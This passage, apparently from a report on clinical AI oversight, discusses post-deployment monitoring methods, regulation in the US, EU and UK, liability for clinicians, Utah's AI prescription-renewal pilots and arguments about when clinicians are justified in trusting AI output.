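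A cumulative sum chart reacts faster to small, lasting changes because it adds up the excess over several months. Suppose reviewers check 400 outputs a month and expect 20 errors at the old rate and 28 at the new one. They could subtract 24, the midpoint, from each month's error count and add the result to a running total that never falls below zero. The total would stay near zero at the old rate and grow by about four a month at the new one. If the hospital investigated whenever the total exceeded 12, it would detect the change after about four months on average, and false alarms would be rare.

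*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can remain accurate overall while getting worse at one hospital, on one generation of devices or for one group of patients. Suppose a tenth of the 400 monthly outputs come from new scanners, on which the error rate is 15% instead of 5%. The overall rate rises only to 6%, and the ordinary control chart would take about three years on average to signal. A separate chart for the new scanners would take two or three months. But more charts produce more false alarms, and a hospital can only make a chart for a group it has thought of.

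### What overrides can reveal

A hospital can count overrides immediately and easily if the software logs them, but the count is hard to interpret. If clinicians used to override 10% of outputs and now override 5%, the system may have improved, or the clinicians may have stopped checking. A rise could mean that the system is making more errors or that clinicians have lost confidence in it. At Penda Health, an expert panel found that most of the rejections it reviewed were of safe advice, so the number of rejections would have been a poor measure of the tool's errors.

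It is more useful to record the clinician's judgement before the output appears, the system's advice and the clinician's final decision. Reviewers can examine a random sample of cases, including those where the clinician and the system agreed. Reviewing only the cases where the clinician overrode the system would miss those where both made the same error.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes tracking the double-fault rate, or how often the clinician and the model are wrong on the same case. It treats a rise in this rate, or a fall in the number of clinician errors that the model catches, as a form of drift. Either can happen without a change in the model's own accuracy.

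When Chanda and colleagues tested the dermatology program CORA, it was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, and physicians were wrong in 215 before they saw its answers. If these errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong in about 27 decisions. They were both wrong in 44, probably because some questions were hard for everyone. After physicians saw CORA's answers, the number of shared errors rose to 61. A hospital that logged only the final decisions could not tell how many of those 61 errors CORA had helped to cause.

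### Agreement between models

Fixed samples and later diagnoses are of little help to a radiologist who wants to know whether today's output is right. Commercial programs rarely let a hospital see how they work, so the hospital can't inspect them for signs of uncertainty either. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, describe a way around this, the Ensembled Monitoring Model, which they developed at Stanford for a program that detects bleeding in the brain on CT scans. It works as follows:

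1. Researchers train five models of different designs to detect brain bleeds, using 18,370 scans from a public collection.
2. Each new scan goes to the commercial program and to the five models, which give their answers independently.
3. The software counts how many of the five agree with the program.
4. The radiologist sees whether to have more confidence in the program's answer than usual, about the same or less.

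If the program reports a bleed, confidence rises when all five agree and falls when two or fewer agree. If it reports no bleed, confidence again rises when all five agree, but falls only when all five disagree.

Fang and colleagues tested this on 2,919 stored scans, of which 1,315 showed a bleed. The commercial program, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared, was wrong on 592. It was wrong on 138 of the 1,617 scans (8.5%) where all five models agreed with it, and on 454 of the 1,302 (35%) where at least one disagreed. The level of agreement therefore helps identify the scans that deserve a closer look.

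Fang and colleagues correctly describe the 138 errors with full agreement as a small percentage of cases, but they are 23% of the program's errors. In 117 of them, the program missed a bleed. (The paper does not define its counts this way, but no other reading matches the 1,315 scans with a bleed.) For those patients, the monitor's output would have been a signal to the radiologist to be more confident in a wrong and dangerous answer. Most of these bleeds were extremely subtle, so the radiologist might have missed them too.

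The value of the warnings depends on how common bleeds are. The table converts the published percentages into approximate numbers per 1,000 scans.

| Scans with a bleed | False reports of a bleed that the monitor flags | Correct reports of a bleed that it flags | Missed bleeds that it flags | Correct "no bleed" answers that it flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 of 26 | 9 | 23 of 121 | 11 |
| 15% | 10 of 32 | 5 | 11 of 61 | 13 |
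| 5% | 11 of 36 | 1 | 4 of 20 | 14 |

When bleeds are rare, the monitor is good at catching the program's false reports of bleeding. Missed bleeds matter more, but the monitor flags only about a fifth of them at any prevalence. At 5% prevalence, it raises about 14 false alarms to find four missed bleeds. Because prevalence can differ between departments of the same hospital, the right thresholds may differ too. At Stanford, about 35% of inpatient scans showed a bleed, compared with about 7% of emergency scans.

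Fang and colleagues assumed that a radiologist would correctly read every scan the monitor flagged, and no radiologists took part. The accuracy gains they reported are therefore upper limits. Clinicians in the experiments with planted errors often stuck with a wrong answer, though a specific warning might help them more than a general instruction to be careful.

They also suggest tracking agreement over time as an early sign of drift, but did not test this. It would need no diagnoses, an advantage over a control chart of errors. But a fall in agreement could mean that the five models, rather than the commercial program, had become worse. And if a new scanner caused the same errors in all six, agreement could stay high while accuracy fell.

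### Late diagnoses and successful treatment

Even correct records of later diagnoses can also be misleading, because some diagnoses arrive much sooner than others. Suppose a program reads 1,000 chest scans in a month, and 25 of the patients have lung cancer. The program flags 20 of them, and biopsies confirm these cancers within weeks. Doctors find the other five over the next two years. Once the biopsies are done, the hospital knows of only the 20 cancers that the program flagged, so the program's sensitivity appears to be 100% instead of 80%.

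A software update then makes the program miss 10 of every 25 cancers. At the end of the next month, the hospital knows of 15 cancers, and the program flagged all of them, so its apparent sensitivity is still 100%. The only early sign is the drop from 20 confirmed cancers to 15, which could easily be due to chance.

When an alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, the alert looks false afterwards. This problem also complicated the study of Epic's sepsis model. Andersen and colleagues warn that a model that affects the outcomes it predicts can appear to lose performance while its real performance is stable.

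In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 will develop sepsis unless they get early treatment. A model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. The table shows what the hospital would record if nobody acted on the alerts, and if staff gave every flagged patient a treatment that prevents 50% or 90% of cases.

| | Nobody acts | Treatment prevents half | Treatment prevents 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
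| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 80 | 40 | 8 |
| Other patients who develop sepsis | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 29% |

The model makes the same predictions in each column, but it looks worse as treatment improves. A hospital that relied on these figures might switch off a model that was preventing 72 cases of sepsis. If developers retrained the model on the later records, it could learn that patients like those it had flagged were at low risk, and stop flagging them.

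The same effect can make a model appear to improve when care is getting worse. If the treatment prevents half of cases but tired staff begin to ignore half of the alerts, the number of flagged patients who develop sepsis rises from 40 to 60. The model's apparent predictive value then rises from 20% to 30%, and its apparent sensitivity from 67% to 75%.

Counting patient outcomes alongside the model's accuracy would help. In the second column, there are 60 sepsis cases instead of 100, a benefit that the accuracy figures don't show. Andersen and colleagues also suggest that outcomes may sometimes be better to monitor, though their reason is that the recorded diagnosis can be unreliable. However, outcomes also change for many other reasons, such as a new ward or a bad winter. A hospital could get a cleaner comparison by withholding a small random share of alerts, but this raises the same ethical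 problem as hiding them in a silent trial.

### How much monitoring hospitals do

Researchers have proposed more ways to monitor clinical AI than they have tested in clinics. Andersen and colleagues screened 13,329 publications up to November 2023 and found 39 that described specific monitoring methods. Of these, a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, another third were simulations, and only nine reported testing or using the methods in a clinic. The review left out publications that gave no metric or statistical method, so hospitals may have done more monitoring than these publications show.

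Surveys give higher figures. According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, 58.1% of the hospitals evaluated or monitored their models after launch in 2024. The share that checked the accuracy of all or most models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share that checked for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%.

These answers come from the hospitals themselves. The survey behind *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* asked what proportion of a hospital's predictive AI had undergone each kind of evaluation, and the researchers counted a hospital as monitoring its AI if it monitored most or all of its predictive models. A hospital could meet that standard and still leave one important model unchecked. The figure also does not distinguish hospitals that compare outputs with diagnoses every month from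 those that look at a dashboard once a year. *From Algorithm to Bedside* is more pessimistic and claims that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated, partly because surveillance rarely has funding.

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, estimate that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025 and that 77% used generative AI, up from 32% in 2024. The monitoring figure for 2024 therefore predates much of this growth. Generative AI is also harder to monitor with the methods above. A sepsis score can be checked against a later diagnosis, but a summary of a patient's history has no single correct version to check against.

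There are few published examples of hospitals doing this well. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a team that monitored a language-model agent in the health record using controlled experiments, scoring of its answers against a guide, clinicians' feedback and technical monitoring. The paper contrasts this with a trial of automatic note-taking in 8,527 visits, which measured documentation time and burnout but not whether the notes were accurate.

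Hospitals seem to put more effort into checks before launch than after it. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports on interviews with 27 US health care leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organisations that had deployed AI from outside suppliers, 92% had evaluated it, but only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated environment for testing. Some leaders used "validation" to mean checking that a workflow functioned, and others used it to mean assessing accuracy, bias and drift over time. Twenty-seven interviews are too few for precise percentages, and the larger surveys also need careful reading because their respondents may mean different things by "validation".

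A hospital that collects the right data must still decide when to act on them. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, lists two unresolved questions: which measures should trigger action, and how to audit a system when diagnoses are late or scarce. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* recommends giving named people the power to pause a tool and requiring a new audit after any material change of version.

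The role of treating clinicians once a system is running is less clear. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of deployed clinical AI. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. This finding is tentative because the summary does not name the review, so readers cannot check what counted as a formal mechanism, and a project may have had one without reporting it. Evans (2026) writes that the many guidelines and frameworks for developing and evaluating decision support systems have limitations in how they cover the involvement of health professionals.

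## What do regulators require of each kind of check?

Few laws require hospitals to keep checking an AI system's performance after launch, though that is due to change in the European Union. Rules on evidence before sale are older and stricter, but they apply only to software that counts as a medical device, which countries define differently.

| | Evidence before sale | Oversight in use |
|---|---|---|
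| United States | For devices, usually proof that the product is equivalent to one already on the market. For much software that explains its advice to clinicians, none | Makers and hospitals report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices |
| European Union | For most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, an outside assessment of the maker's evidence | Makers monitor performance. From August 2028, hospitals must also assign trained people to oversee AI in medical devices |
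| Great Britain | Older device rules, under which makers can certify some software themselves | Makers have had stricter monitoring duties since June 2025. NHS hospitals in England manage the risks of health software under a safety standard |

### The United States

Most AI devices reach the US market through FDA clearance. The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, meaning about as safe and effective for the same use. Clearance rests mainly on in-vitro validation, which for a program that reads images usually means a test on stored scans, sometimes with a reader study. Makers rarely have to run a trial that follows patients. New kinds of device go through a separate route, and the riskiest need full approval with stronger clinical evidence.

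Clearance does not guarantee good results in a particular hospital. The FDA-cleared brain-bleed program that Fang and colleagues monitored made errors on about a fifth of the cases in a test set where bleeds were unusually common.

Some decision support software needs no clearance at all. Congress excluded it from the definition of a device in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The guidance is not legally binding. To escape device regulation, software must meet all four of these conditions:

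- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as heart tracings.
- It works from medical information about the patient, such as symptoms and single test results, or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
- It offers recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

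The FDA treats programs that read thyroid ultrasound as medical devices because it counts measuring a suspected nodule as image analysis. Software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is also a device, even if it uses only the patient's record, because the alarm is a specific output that supports an urgent decision. A language model that reads a clinician's notes and lists possible diagnoses could be exempt from regulation if the clinician can review the basis for the list.

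A small change in a program's purpose can determine whether the FDA regulates it. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted the risk over the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it.

The 2026 version is also looser than the 2022 version, which generally treated software as a device if it gave a single specific recommendation. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), expects makers to sell more products without premarket review as a result.

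The most important condition for clinician oversight is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. The FDA recommends that makers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. They should describe the algorithm's development, data and validation results in plain language. The software should show relevant details about each patient and identify any missing data. The FDA excludes urgent decisions because clinicians have too little time to review the basis and automation bias increases.

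In one of the FDA's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram counts as a device because the clinician cannot tell which inputs it used, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables drove the recommendation. It counts as a device even though its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and clinicians have time to consider its advice.

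In effect, the FDA accepts a clinician's ability to check the software as a replacement for its own check before sale. This is a weak replacement because the condition concerns what the software discloses, and nobody has to measure whether clinicians catch the software's errors. The FDA says only that developers may in some cases need usability testing to show that they meet the condition. Chanda and colleagues' dermatology program showed its sources, as the condition favours, but physicians still often gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one. A maker also has to describe its validation results, but the FDA does not review them before sale if the software is not a device.

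It is also unclear how a general-purpose language model would meet the condition. Such a model can cite a guideline and list the findings it used, but neither its maker nor a clinician can fully trace how those findings led to its answer.

Once a device is on sale, its maker must report deaths and serious injuries that it may have caused, and hospitals have reporting duties too. These reports cannot give an error rate, and neither can a hospital's reviews of single failures. A maker can also submit a plan for future updates along with the device and, if the FDA clears the plan, make those updates without a new application. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including how to detect drift, so it did not yet have a settled method.

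### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs a diagnosis or treatment decision generally counts as a medical device, even if clinicians can review its reasoning. In most cases, an independent body must assess the maker's evidence before the product can carry the CE mark required for sale. The maker must also keep collecting data on safety and performance after the product goes on sale.

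The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, expect this category to include diagnostic tools, clinical decision support and patient triage. They describe the Act and the device rules as complementary, with the device rules covering clinical safety and performance and the Act covering matters such as transparency, bias and fundamental rights.

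Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. But awareness may not be enough, since planted errors misled the physicians in the trial in Pakistan even though they had trained in judging such output critically.

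Article 26 applies to the organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. They must follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and make sure the input data they control are suitable. They must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. This wording could help clinicians, because a doctor who has two minutes per case, or who needs a manager's permission to override the system, arguably lacks the support or authority the article requires.

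Guidance from Dennstädt and colleagues also includes testing the system at the hospital's own site. Breaching the duties for high-risk systems can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready.

Hospitals do not yet have to comply with Article 26. Dennstädt and colleagues give August 2026 as the deadline, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new deadline is December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as triage of emergency patients, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. The device rules still apply in the meantime.

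### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Great Britain under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU law. Northern Ireland follows the EU's current device rules. Some decision support software falls into the lowest risk class, where the maker declares that its product complies and no outside body assesses the evidence. The MHRA has said it wants to move much of this software into higher classes. Great Britain also accepts devices with the EU's CE mark, so many products arrive with evidence prepared for EU rules.

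Requirements after sale have changed more than those before sale. Since June 2025, makers have had to follow more detailed rules on monitoring their devices and reporting serious incidents. Hospitals have no AI-specific duty like Article 26, but NHS organisations in England must follow a safety standard for health software, DCB0160. It requires them to identify and record hazards and have a qualified clinician take responsibility for the safety assessment.

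The MHRA is still deciding what to require of AI specifically. Through its AI Airlock programme, it works with makers on particular products to find out what evidence would be adequate. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to recommend a new framework for AI in healthcare. The commission's chair, Alastair Denniston, is a co-author of the Kenyan trial.

### Does a clinician's approval protect patients or developers?

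Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. They note that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. This approach, which comes from engineering, is appealing because hospitals can adopt AI quickly while a person guards against its mistakes. But it assumes that clinicians who are already short of time can care for patients and also reliably detect errors in systems whose workings they cannot see.

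Their point is strongest for the least-tested software. They observe that emergency departments often use risk scores that the hospital developed and no regulator has reviewed, and that generative AI in primary care is often general-purpose and unregulated, while radiology AI is regulated as a device. For the unregulated tools, the clinician's approval may be the only required check. The doctor is then responsible for errors that a test before sale might have found.

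The strongest reason to keep approval is that an imperfect check can still prevent harm. The officers in Kenya stopped some of the unsafe advice, and all of it might have reached patients if the software had acted by itself. A clinician may also have information that the system lacks, such as that a patient cannot afford a test. Approval also gives the patient a person to question and, if necessary, hold responsible. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) partly agree with the critics. They argue in *Beyond Automation* that oversight takes competence and independent judgement, not just a human presence.

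Toro-Tobon and colleagues make a good case against treating approval as a failsafe, but they don't show that patients would be safer without it. Their case suggests that a maker who relies on clinicians to catch errors should have to show how many they catch. None of the rules described above clearly requires this. Article 14 comes closest, because it requires the maker to make effective oversight possible.

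### Who is liable when the doctor follows or overrides the system?

Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so the best guide is ordinary negligence law. A court generally compares what the doctor did with what a reasonably careful doctor would have done, and asks whether the difference caused the injury. The table applies this reasoning to a system that gives one recommendation.

| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
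|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows it | No injury from the advice | The patient may sue the doctor, who is in a weak position if the advice departed from normal practice. The maker may also be liable |
| Doctor overrides it | The patient may sue the doctor, and the record shows a warning that the doctor dismissed | No injury, but the doctor has had to justify the override |

The doctor risks liability in both cases where the patient is harmed. Following advice that matches normal practice carries fairly little legal risk even if the advice proves wrong, because a careful colleague might have done the same. Following unusual advice is riskier. This gives doctors a reason to use the system mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway, which limits its benefit when its advice is better than their own judgment.

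Fear of liability can also discourage clinicians from overriding an AI system when they should, so fewer of its errors would be corrected. In Toro-Tobon and colleagues' example of the suspected cyst, a clinician who overrides the thyroid program and is wrong could be liable for delaying a cancer diagnosis. Biopsying every flagged nodule would protect the clinician legally, but where cancer is rare, most of those nodules are benign, so many patients would undergo an unnecessary procedure.

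What counts as careful practice will probably change. Tambone and colleagues use the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which a validated AI capability is so established, accessible and integrated into care that doctors can reasonably be expected to consider it. Doctors who don't use AI before that point face little risk of liability, but after it a patient could argue that a careful doctor would have consulted the system. Whether that argument succeeded would depend on the country and on how well the system had been validated, so better evidence before sale would also affect liability.

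Makers can also be liable. A new EU directive on defective products, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, explicitly covers software and does not require patients to prove that the maker was careless. A maker could still argue that its instructions told clinicians to verify every output and that the doctor's failure to do so caused the injury. Toro-Tobon and colleagues' concern would then also apply to liability cases.

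### Systems that act without case-by-case approval

Some systems already do more than advise. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a scale with five levels of clinical autonomy. The examples in the table follow from the paper's definitions but are not taken from it.

| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Supplies information | A tool that looks up a clinical guideline |
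| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends something about a patient | S-Detect's label, AI Consult's alerts |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that a person must authorise | The message to the patient that g-AMIE drafts and a physician sends |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits without a person authorising each case | Automatic renewal of certain prescriptions |
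| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care and adapts what it does over time | None of the systems described so far |

The two most important boundaries are those where A2 and A3 begin. At A2, the system starts preparing actions that are ready to carry out, so someone must give explicit and informed permission in each case. That permission is no longer necessary at A3. Liu and Liu classify a specific task in a specific workflow rather than a whole product, so the same software could be at A3 when it renews a prescription for blood pressure tablets and at A1 when it comments on chest pain.

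Liu and Liu also propose two documents. An "automation scope of practice" would set out what the system may do and under what conditions, much as a licence does for a nurse or physician assistant. An "autonomy safety case" would link that permission to evidence from the place where the system runs and to the remaining risks. If the conditions no longer held, the hospital would reduce the system's autonomy or suspend it. Liu and Liu do not regard more autonomy as a goal, and say A1 or A2 may remain the right level. Their scale is a proposal, and they say others still need to test whether different people would classify the same system the same way.

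### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions, in a pilot with the company Doctronic. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to its contract. The steps appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026):

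1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks about the condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests that are due.
4. It renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a physician licensed in Utah.

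Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can refer it to a physician, and patients can ask for a physician at any time. The system may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. But the about 190 drugs it may renew include the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, and renewing any of these wrongly can be dangerous.

The agreement reduces physician review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians check every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy, and then they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. After patient 250, the system moves from A2 to A3 on Liu and Liu's scale, and the review can detect an error but no longer stops it from reaching the patient.

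Even if the physicians found no dangerous renewal among the first 250 patients, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.2% on the share of patients who receive one. After 1,250 patients without a dangerous renewal, the limit would be about 0.24%. These limits are respectable for such a pilot, but they assume that the reviewers would recognise every dangerous renewal.

The final phase is much less likely to detect dangerous renewals. If the system made 2,000 renewals a month and one in 500 was dangerous, there would be four dangerous renewals a month. A random 10% sample would include at least one of them in about a third of months, and a 5% sample in about a fifth. The agreement lists what to measure at each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but its section on case review does not set a pass mark for moving to the next phase.

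Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the system recommended it. When the system declined to renew, physicians agreed about 69% of the time and otherwise considered it too cautious. At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals, about 22 of them supported by neither physician, and 280 refusals, about 87 of which physicians would consider too cautious.

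The 97% figure offers limited reassurance. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had doubts, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they were judging a decision the AI had already made from information it had gathered. As with g-AMIE's interviews, they could easily miss a question the AI never asked. The report gives no comparable figure for renewals that physicians write themselves, and physicians evidently disagree about some of these cases. The state has started an independent review.

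According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months of the pilot, and the cases where physicians and the system disagreed carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses to deliberate misuse, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that patients not taking their medicines, partly because renewals are hard to get, causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US. If so, requiring a physician's approval can also cause harm, but the pilot has not yet been shown to reduce it.

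The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) refused on the grounds that a physician was still reviewing every refill and the pilot therefore met the standard of care. That was a fair answer in April, but it will not apply in the pilot's later phases. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

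Under the FDA's guidance, software that makes recommendations to patients instead of health professionals meets the definition of a device. But Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Utah therefore has to judge both the evidence before launch and the oversight afterwards.

Responsibility is clearer here than in the usual arrangement with a clinician in the loop. The agreement makes Doctronic fully responsible for running and monitoring the system, and harmed patients keep their right to sue. The company says it has malpractice insurance covering the AI, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026).

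Utah approved three more pilots in October 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes one from August AI for refills, one from Expect Fitness for pelvic floor therapy plans, and one from Nolla Health for acne. All three start with review by licensed clinicians. The state has tightened some terms. August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The August AI pilot also has clearer liability provisions and third-party evaluation, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

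Nolla's system goes further than Doctronic's because it writes new prescriptions, though only for eight acne treatments that patients apply to the skin. It scores the acne from a scan of the patient's face, combines the score with their medical history and chooses a drug. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, reviews those for the next 400 weekly after they are issued, and then checks at least 10% each month. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so a short period of full review is easier to justify for these drugs than for blood thinners.

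HealthDay also reports that each of Nolla's prescriptions will carry a clinician's name, even though no person writes it. If a patient is harmed, it may be unclear whether that clinician made a decision that a court could hold them responsible for.

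## When is a clinician justified in trusting the system?

A clinician needs reasons to believe the label a system gives a nodule. Liability law doesn't provide them, because it determines who may have to answer for a mistake. Some reasons are about the system in general, for example that it was right on 90% of the scans in a careful test. Others are about this output for this patient, for example that the scan is sharp and the patient resembles those in the test. A clinician may have excellent reasons to trust a system in general even when it reads a particular scan badly.

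Philosophers and ethicists disagree about what justifies a clinician in trusting a system. Some think it is enough that the system is reliable, while others also ask for an explanation of each output. A third view is that trust should follow a period of close supervision, and a fourth is that it depends on the institution that vouches for the tool.

### Is a reliable system enough?

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a clinician can be justified in believing the answer of a "black box" system, one so complex that nobody can follow how it gets from a scan to an answer. Their theory, computational reliabilism, holds that people may believe a system's results if the system gives trustworthy results most of the time. They give the example of an imaginary program that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the program is reliable, medical staff are justified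 in believing that a dose is right, even though they can't reconstruct the calculation.

Staff then need some way to tell that the program is reliable. Durán and Jongsma take four indicators from earlier work on computer simulations:

- verification and validation, which compare results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which examines whether a result reflects the problem itself or a quirk of the model
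- the history of successful and failed uses
- the judgement of experts

A test on stored scans is a form of validation, and a hospital's monitoring adds to the history of uses.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations could replace these indicators. The explanation of a black box usually comes from another program that approximates it, so the user must also trust that program, which may be just as hard to understand. Durán and Jongsma are less clear about whether explanations are needed in addition to the indicators. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that Durán and Jongsma's article calls transparency unnecessary in one place and necessary in another. In later work, Durán presents the theory as not depending on seeing inside the algorithm.

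A reliable algorithm can justify a clinician's belief about a patient's risk without settling the treatment. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. One physician may give antibiotics at once, while another may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, even though both believe the algorithm and want to keep the baby safe.

In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) calls a bolder position the "Validation View": once a system has passed validation to the standards for drugs and medical devices, clinicians are justified in using its output in their decisions. Supporters point out that doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism remains unknown after decades of research, because trials have shown that they work.

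The main objection is that a reliable system may not stay reliable. Véliz and colleagues imagine a system that has learned, in doubtful cases, to diagnose a more serious cancer if the patient lives near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed, and the system exaggerates the seriousness of cancer in patients from that area. Some have unnecessary surgery, and afterwards it is hard to tell that the tumour would have done no harm. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment, and that the indicators of computational reliabilism would not. But a trial that ended before the factory closed would not have revealed it either. The example seems to support repeating the checks more than it supports relying on one kind of check.

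Durán and Jongsma can accept this. They had already noted that the cancer program Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. *Response to our reviewers* (2021) adds that their list of indicators is open and could include a measure of uncertainty. Such a measure could also give a clinician a reason that applies to the individual case. For example, a radiologist who knows how many of Fang and colleagues' five models agree with the brain-bleed program has more evidence than the program's average accuracy alone.

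Even when a system is highly accurate, its output may also not mean what the user thinks it means. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a network that Wu and Zhang trained on over 1,850 identity photographs to label people as criminals or non-criminals. Its AUC was 0.954. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to about 48%, as one would expect if it had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still thinks nobody could be justified in believing that a person is a criminal on the basis of this output. He therefore wants evidence of sound scientific practice and scrutiny by the relevant communities, as well as of technical performance. In medicine, this would include asking whether the recorded diagnosis is a good reference standard and whether the system's inputs could plausibly reveal the disease.

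### Explanations for decisions that patients share

Holm defends what he calls the Explanation View, that clinicians are justified in using a black-box output only if an explanation generated afterwards lets them understand why the system produced it. His argument rests on shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient discuss the options using the same information. He takes an example from Bjerring and Busch, in which a system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her how well the system did in tests, but not why it ranked this operation above the alternatives. Holm thinks she needs to know why to make an informed choice. He accepts that validation may be enough for decisions that don't call for this kind of discussion.

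Durán and Jongsma think the doctor should be able to explain the treatments rather than the algorithm. They suggest that the system offer several suitable treatments instead of one, and that the patient receive information about risks and side effects. This would meet much of Holm's concern, since a patient considering surgery probably cares more about survival and recovery than about which inputs raised a score. But she may also want to know whether the system took account of an earlier illness, and a list of the most influential inputs could help with that.

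Critics raise two problems with explanations generated after the fact. A heatmap doesn't show what about the highlighted area mattered, so clinicians tend to assume it was whatever they would have found important. The explanation may also be plausible but inaccurate, because it comes from a simpler model that works differently from the original. Holm replies that developers can add text naming the relevant features, and that simplified models can still explain. The ideal gas law, for example, is a simplification but helps people understand how gases behave.

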